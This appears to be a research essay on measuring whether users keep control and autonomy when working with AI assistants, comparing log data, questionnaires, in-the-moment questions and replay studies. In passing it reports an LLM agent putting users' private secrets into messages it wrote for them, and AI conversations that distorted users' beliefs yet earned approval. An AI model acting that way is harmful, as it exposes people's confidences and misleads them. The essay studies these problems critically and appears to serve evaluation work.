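Fifty conversations are too few to test labels this rare. The 0.076% with severe potential for distorted beliefs comes to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first filter. If Opus wrongly labelled 1% of the filtered conversations as severe, those errors alone could account for the whole figure, and a check of 50 random filtered conversations would miss them about 60% of the time. The sample the human checked wasn't random, because the researchers included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had predicted to be severe. This was sensible, since 50 random conversations would probably have contained no severe cases, but it makes the error rate in ordinary use harder to estimate. Sharma and colleagues describe the results as a broad picture and warn against treating them as precise.

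The researchers checked the evidence for actual disempowerment less thoroughly. They adjusted the instructions until the model's output matched their own judgement on "a handful" of real cases. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations in so large a dataset. This shows that false alarms were rare among all conversations, but it doesn't show that they were rare among the flagged ones. If 200 of the 270 cases of distorted action were mistakes, the model would still have wrongly flagged only one conversation in 7,500. The researchers found no real case of distorted value judgement to test the model on, although the approval ratings imply that the model flagged some in the rated conversations.

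The codebook was meant to find users who put the AI above themselves, but the model sometimes flagged conversations that showed the reverse. Among the 539 conversations behind the analysis of authority, the second most common pattern was users who made Claude call them "Master".

### Raters that share mistakes

Having a second model label the same episodes will not reveal mistakes that both models make. Suppose each mislabels 20 of 100 episodes as in control or not in control. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 68 episodes, and the researcher can tell from the low figure that something is wrong. If they mislabel the same 20, they will agree on all 100 and kappa will be 1, but a fifth of the labels will still be wrong. A third model would help only in the first case, where a majority vote would cut the errors to about 10%.

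*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and another type of model grade work against set criteria. The two types made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible explanations include shared training data, overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid the highest levels. On a severity scale, that tendency would lead the models to agree with each other while understating the worst cases. The humans also disagreed among themselves, which could explain some of the models' lower agreement with the human labels.

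*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models that graded other models' answers. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the grader's own company. In the disempowerment study, Claude judged conversations with Claude. If an earlier reply endorsed a false claim that Opus would also accept, Opus is unlikely to label the conversation as distorting anyone's beliefs. The check on the first filter had the same weakness. Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, but the study did not report how many conversations both models missed that a human would have kept.

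Models can also respond to wording that makes little difference to people. In a related experiment with invented conversations, Sharma and colleagues noticed that Opus sometimes gave different labels to two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". At other times the labels differed for no apparent reason. Running the same model twice on the same episodes would reveal these unexplained differences, but not the sensitivity to wording.

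Members of a human panel can also share a point of view. Five online workers scored every SummEval summary, following the same instructions as the three experts. Both panels were consistent. For coherence, Narayanan puts the reliability of the average score at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the workers, where 1 would mean no noise. Yet the two panels' scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 depending on the quality rated. The experts' scores varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the workers' varied mainly with the article being summarized. The same language model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the workers'. Moving from the smallest model tested to one 64 times larger improved agreement only with the experts.

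This is one dataset about summaries, and the panels also followed different procedures, so the raters' backgrounds may not have caused the difference. But groups of raters could easily disagree about user control too. Security auditors who read Ana's log might look for checks before she pressed send, while colleagues who use the assistant every day might look at whether she could have recalled the message. Each group could reach a kappa of 0.85 within itself, yet the two could label different episodes as showing control. The company would need to report who its raters were. It could also test their labels against evidence neither group had judged, for instance by pausing a few users just before they send a message and asking who will receive it.

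## Checking logs against what users report

A company could get evidence from a user such as Ana by pausing her just before she sends a message and asking who will receive it. It could also send her a questionnaire at the end of the day, or play back a recording of her session and ask what she was doing at each point.

| Method | What it captures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire afterwards | Her overall impression | She has to turn a whole session into a few ratings |
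| Question at the moment of action | What she knows or feels just then | It interrupts her and may prompt her to check |
| Replay | What she was doing between two logged events | It is slow, and she already knows how things turned out |

### What the questionnaires ask

Questionnaires need the fewest resources of the three, but two scales with similar names can measure different things. *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of people refining a robot's task plans, used a five-item scale of perceived autonomy. Participants rated from 1 to 5 their agreement with statements such as "The system let me do things my own way" and "The system helped me make my own decisions". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, used a scale about life in general, with items such as "In my daily life, I frequently have to do what I am told". Ana's answer to that item could change because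 she got a new manager, even if the assistant stayed the same.

Scales for the sense of agency differ in the same way. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) has 13 statements about people's general belief that they control their own actions, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "My actions just happen without my intention". When 91 people answered again two months later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 for the positive statements and 0.74 for the negative ones. A measure of a general belief ought to be that stable, but this makes it poorly suited to detecting whether last week's software update took control away from anyone. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) therefore reworded seven of the items to ask about authorship with generative AI. Another scale, originally for hypnosis, asks only about the experience that has just ended. *Non-hierarchical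 Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* used a general version of it in virtual reality, with items such as "I chose how to respond".

Some scales also mix up autonomy with related concepts. One of the five autonomy items in *SHRIMP* is "The system let me be in control of what I did". Someone who deliberately installs software to lock themselves out of social media would have to disagree, and would get a lower autonomy score for a choice they fully endorse. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 22 studies of people working with robots and found autonomy and agency mixed up in a similar way. They suggest that people may need to feel they are the agents of their actions before they can experience those actions as fitting their values, but add that nobody has yet shown this.

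### Asking in the moment, and replaying the session

Asking people questions as they act relies less on memory, but they don't always answer. Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022), in *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, questioned 159 adolescents six times a day for three weeks. The average participant gave 79 valid answers out of a possible 126. If an email assistant asked Ana as often, she would probably skip the question when she was busiest, which is also when she is most likely to send a draft unread. The question can also change her behaviour, because being asked who will receive a message may prompt her to check.

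Asking people to label a recording afterwards avoids interrupting their work. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used this method with 21 programmers from a single large organisation, 11 of whom had never used GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Each programmer worked on a set task for up to 20 minutes with Copilot switched on. Straight afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen, which the researchers had cut into segments wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or the programmer accepted or rejected one. They labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as "writing new code" or "waiting for suggestion", or chose "I don't know".

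The programmers produced 3,137 labels. By their own account, they spent an average of 22.4% of the session checking Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14.05% writing new code. Activities that existed only because of Copilot took up 51.5% of the time. An ordinary log would not show how the programmers spent their time, because it records only the suggestions and the responses to them.

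The label "deferring thought for later" is particularly useful for interpreting acceptances. It means the programmer accepted a suggestion without fully checking it but planned to check it afterwards. Some did this because Copilot displayed its suggestions in plain grey and they wanted to read the code with colour highlighting. Others wanted to see several lines together before judging any of them. In 53.2% of these cases, they checked the suggestion next. They edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

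When review time includes this later checking, the average for the deferred suggestions rises from 3.25 seconds to 15.21. A very quick acceptance can therefore show that someone didn't read the code before accepting it, but they may have read it later. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, say, ten minutes.

The labels are still self-reports. A programmer who accepted a suggestion without reading it could choose "deferring thought for later" over the less flattering "not thinking", and in nearly half of the deferred cases the programmer didn't go straight on to check. Two people may also use "checking" for different amounts of effort. Each segment could have only one label, so a programmer who read a suggestion and then started typing had to label the whole segment as typing. Another 353 responses were "I don't know", mostly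 from two people whose video was unclear. Replay also takes a lot of time, since each one-hour appointment yielded about 12 minutes of coding.

None of the 12 labels is about autonomy. A company could add some, such as "I had already decided" or "I went along with it", but Ana would then have to explain her actions rather than describe them, and people's explanations are less reliable.

### Feeling autonomous with one button to press

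Experiments can show how people's reports change when researchers vary how much choice those people have. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, analysed data from 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second flights, each of which ended in an emergency such as a low battery or strong wind. They then had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. Everyone saw the same six actions, but for some participants the AI greyed out those it didn't recommend, leaving one, two or four that they could select. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable, while in the tenth every action led to a crash.

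After rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10, participants rated two statements about autonomy from 1 to 7. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". The other, which counted in reverse, was about feeling too restricted by the available actions to make one's own decisions. The coefficients of the paper's statistical model imply these average scores:

| Selectable actions | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
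|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

Over the whole experiment, people with one available action felt significantly less autonomous than each of the other groups. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions. Yet they saved more drones and decided faster, because the only button they could press was the right one. If the log left out the greyed-out options, they would look like the best supervisors in the experiment.

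Users' reports have problems too. People with one selectable action could only select it or let the drone crash, but they still rated their autonomy close to 4, the middle of the scale. People felt about as autonomous with two actions as with six. Faas and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make people feel autonomous without giving them real influence.

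Success may also have affected the ratings. Among participants with at least two actions, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. Feeling autonomous may help people perform better, but participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, so success could also have made them feel more autonomous. The statement about preventing crashes also seems to measure competence as much as autonomy. In round 10, when nobody could save the drone, average autonomy ratings fell in all four groups (though barely in the group with four actions), even though nobody had fewer buttons.

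### Agents that hand decisions back

People can feel less in control when an agent constantly asks for approval than when it asks only after detecting a risk. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* reports this finding from an experiment that also tested whether people noticed what the agent was doing. The 450 participants told the researchers real facts about themselves, including some they wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then wrote five messages on their behalf in a simulated work meeting or family discussion about a trip. Depending on the group, it asked for approval of every message, asked only when a second AI model detected sensitive information, or never asked.

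Asking only about risks raised reported control by an estimated 0.48, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.09 to 0.84). The questions about control covered only who could access participants' personal information, how the agent used it and what the agent revealed, not the agent's other decisions.

Some participants had an agent with access to all their secrets, and in every one of those cases it put at least one secret into a message. The researchers asked afterwards whether the messages had contained anything sensitive:

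| When the agent asked for approval | Noticed sensitive information | Noticed it and removed at least some |
|---|---|---|
| For every message | 31 of 50 (62%) | 30 of 50 |
| Only when it detected a risk | 34 of 50 (68%) | 28 of 50 |
| Never | 29 of 50 (58%) | Could not edit |

The researchers conclude that asking only about risky messages helps people identify leaks. But that conclusion rests on a difference of three people, and slightly fewer people in the group asked only about risky messages both noticed a leak and acted on it. The detector also missed about one in six of the messages that contained a secret, and an agent that asked only about risky messages sent these without review. There is therefore better evidence that these users felt more in control than that they had more control. Approving every message did not guarantee awareness either, since 19 of the 50 people who did so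 said the messages had contained nothing sensitive.

### How far logs and reports agree about media use

Researchers have compared logs with reports most thoroughly for time spent on phones and social media. In Verbeij and colleagues' study, adolescents estimated how long they had used Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the previous hour, and software on their phones recorded their use. On average, they estimated nearly 14 minutes, but the software recorded about six.

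Across people, the correlation between reports and logs was 0.44, which measures how well the reports identified the heavier users. Within people it was only 0.30, which measures how well the reports identified the hours when someone used the apps more than usual. A company that wants to know whether an update changed Ana's sense of control needs within-person accuracy.

Verbeij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two measures have "comparable predictive validity", meaning that they relate to other things in similar ways. This was clearly true for friendship. Adolescents felt closer to their friends after using the apps more, and the effect was almost identical for reports (0.094) and logs (0.096). For well-being, however, the reports showed no effect (0.004) and the logs showed a small positive one (0.058). The researchers counted this as moderate agreement, although the difference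 was statistically significant. Most of the effects were also close to zero, which makes it easy for two measures to give similar results. The measures differed more in their results for individual adolescents. Social media lowered self-esteem in 33% of them according to the reports, compared with 2% according to the logs.

A user's report can be right even when the log disagrees with it. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared three weeks of phone logs from 495 adolescents with what they reported for the same period. The correlation was 0.45 for total screen time and 0.64 for social media, but only 0.08 for gaming. The adolescents reported about two and a half hours of gaming a day, while the logs showed half an hour. By their own estimates, only a third of their gaming took place on a phone, so the logs had probably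 missed most of it. Similarly, an email assistant's log would not show that Ana had checked the assistant's drafts with a colleague in person.

Similar averages can also hide disagreement between logs and reports. Zhao and colleagues found that total screen time averaged 4.89 hours a day in the logs and 4.73 in the reports. But the correlation between the two was 0.45, so many people must have overestimated or underestimated their screen time, and their errors largely cancelled out in the average.

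Rating scales add another difficulty, because people use the same word for very different amounts. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 TikTok users how often they had used the app in the past month and compared the answers with TikTok's own records. The answers correlated at 0.55 with the number of videos each user had been shown and at 0.65 with the number of sessions. But among the people who answered "sometimes", one had been shown 99 videos and another 19,526. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged media use.

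These figures are a warning for anyone who wants to validate a measure of control, because time is easier to report than control. A good enough log can show who misjudged their hours on TikTok, but control has no unit and depends partly on things that never happened. To know whether she could have stopped the assistant, Ana may have to think about a button she has never pressed. She may also not know everything the assistant did.

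A low correlation is also harder to interpret for control than for hours. At least one figure must be wrong when reported and logged hours disagree, but Ana's edit rate and her sense of control may both be accurate measures of different things.

### Why a sincere report can be wrong

People sometimes explain their choices with reasons that didn't affect those choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an example in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. Almost all of them denied that its position could have influenced them.

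People can defend a choice they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their supposed choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

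Similarly, some of the people in the investment experiment who sent the substituted suspension letter may have come to prefer suspension because they had apparently chosen it.

These psychology experiments involved choices that hardly mattered. Someone who has spent a month deciding whether to move to another city probably knows more about their reasons. But approving an email draft is more like choosing stockings than moving to another city, so Ana's explanation of why she pressed "send" deserves some caution.

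Users can also feel in control, or be content, when they have lost control, as suggested by the above-average approval for Claude conversations that distorted users' beliefs.

### Measuring agency without asking about it

*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that explicit reports of agency have another weakness, because participants may say what they think the experimenter expects. Some psychologists have therefore looked for indirect measures. The best known is intentional binding, in which people perceive an action and its result as closer together in time than they really are.

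*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the usual test. A participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and reports where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In some trials only one of these events happens, which shows how the participant judges the timing of each event alone. In the others, the key press produces the tone after a short delay.

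Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the press, and the participant judges both events perfectly when they occur alone. When they occur together, the participant places the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early:

```
binding = delay in judged press + advance in judged tone
        = 15 + 45
        = 60 milliseconds
```

The main argument for treating binding as a measure of agency is that early experiments found it only for voluntary actions. *Beyond the "urge to move"* reports that binding did not occur when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's finger move. Tapal and colleagues also describe an aircraft navigation experiment in which binding varied with how much manual control participants thought they had, from full control to none, which is close to what a designer of automated systems would want to measure.

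Critics think binding comes from perceiving cause and effect. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early experiments had methodological flaws, and that later ones found comparable binding without intended actions. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* describes a growing body of research that favours causation over intention as the explanation. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggested that binding might need only a voluntary action that controls when the tone occurs, and that the brain might not need to predict which tone will follow. It left open whether this weakened the link between binding and agency.

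Binding also often doesn't correlate with what people say about their agency in the same situation, as both Tapal and colleagues and *Measuring the Sense of Agency* point out. The two might measure different parts of the experience, such as an immediate feeling and a later judgement, or binding might not measure agency at all, and the missing correlation doesn't show which is true.

The dispute has limited relevance to AI products. When Ben approves a draft without reading it, he still presses the key voluntarily, and the press still sends the message. So both theories predict that he would show binding, just as Ana would. Even if binding measures the feeling of agency perfectly, it can't show whether he knew what he was sending.

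### When the log and the report agree or conflict

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way of testing this kind of evidence in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It measures at least two concepts with at least two methods and compares all the correlations. Suppose a company studies several hundred users of an email assistant. Its logs show how many planted errors each person corrects (control) and how many suggestions they refuse that conflict with goals they have set (autonomy). A questionnaire asks about both. The invented results might look like this:

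| | Control, log | Autonomy, log | Control, report | Autonomy, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, log | (0.80) | | | |
| Autonomy, log | 0.55 | (0.70) | | |
| Control, report | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Autonomy, report | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is with itself. The company would hope that two methods of measuring the same concept correlate highly, but the correlations are only 0.35 for control and 0.30 for autonomy. Noise can't explain such low figures. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85, the two measures of control could correlate at up to about 0.82, the square root of 0.80 × 0.85.

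The correlations between different concepts measured by the same method are higher, at 0.55 in the logs and 0.70 in the questionnaire. How the company measures something therefore affects the results more than what it is trying to measure. Attentive people may do well on both log measures, while people who like the assistant may rate it highly on everything. Encouragingly, each report correlates better with the log measure of its own concept than with the log measure of the other concept. If the correlations for the same concept were around 0.60 and all the others around 0.25, the company would have much better grounds for claiming that it had measured control and autonomy separately.

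The matrix describes a group of users. For a single user, the log and the report can combine in four ways:

| Planted errors | User's report | What it could mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects most | Felt in control | The user had control, at least over what the errors tested | Whether they also knew about actions outside the draft |
| Corrects most | Did not feel in control | The checking is a burden, or the user has noticed something they can't change | Which options they had, and who was putting pressure on them |
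| Misses most | Felt in control | The user delegated on purpose, or has a false sense of control | Whether they know what went out and accept it |
| Misses most | Did not feel in control | The user lacked control and knew it, or judged themselves harshly after learning about the errors | Whether they could have stopped the assistant, and when they answered |

Agreement between the log and the user's report is reassuring only if the two could have disagreed. If the assistant congratulates Ana each time she corrects an error and then asks whether she felt in control, her answer partly repeats what the assistant told her. The company should ask her before the assistant gives any feedback.

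When logs and user reports conflict, a factual question is often more useful than asking for another rating. Suppose Ana let several planted errors through but says she felt in control. The company could ask her what the assistant sent that afternoon and to whom, then show her the record. If she didn't know it had written to a client, her sense of control was mistaken. If she knew, and had decided that a wrong date in a routine reminder wasn't worth her time, the errors are only weak evidence that she lacked control.
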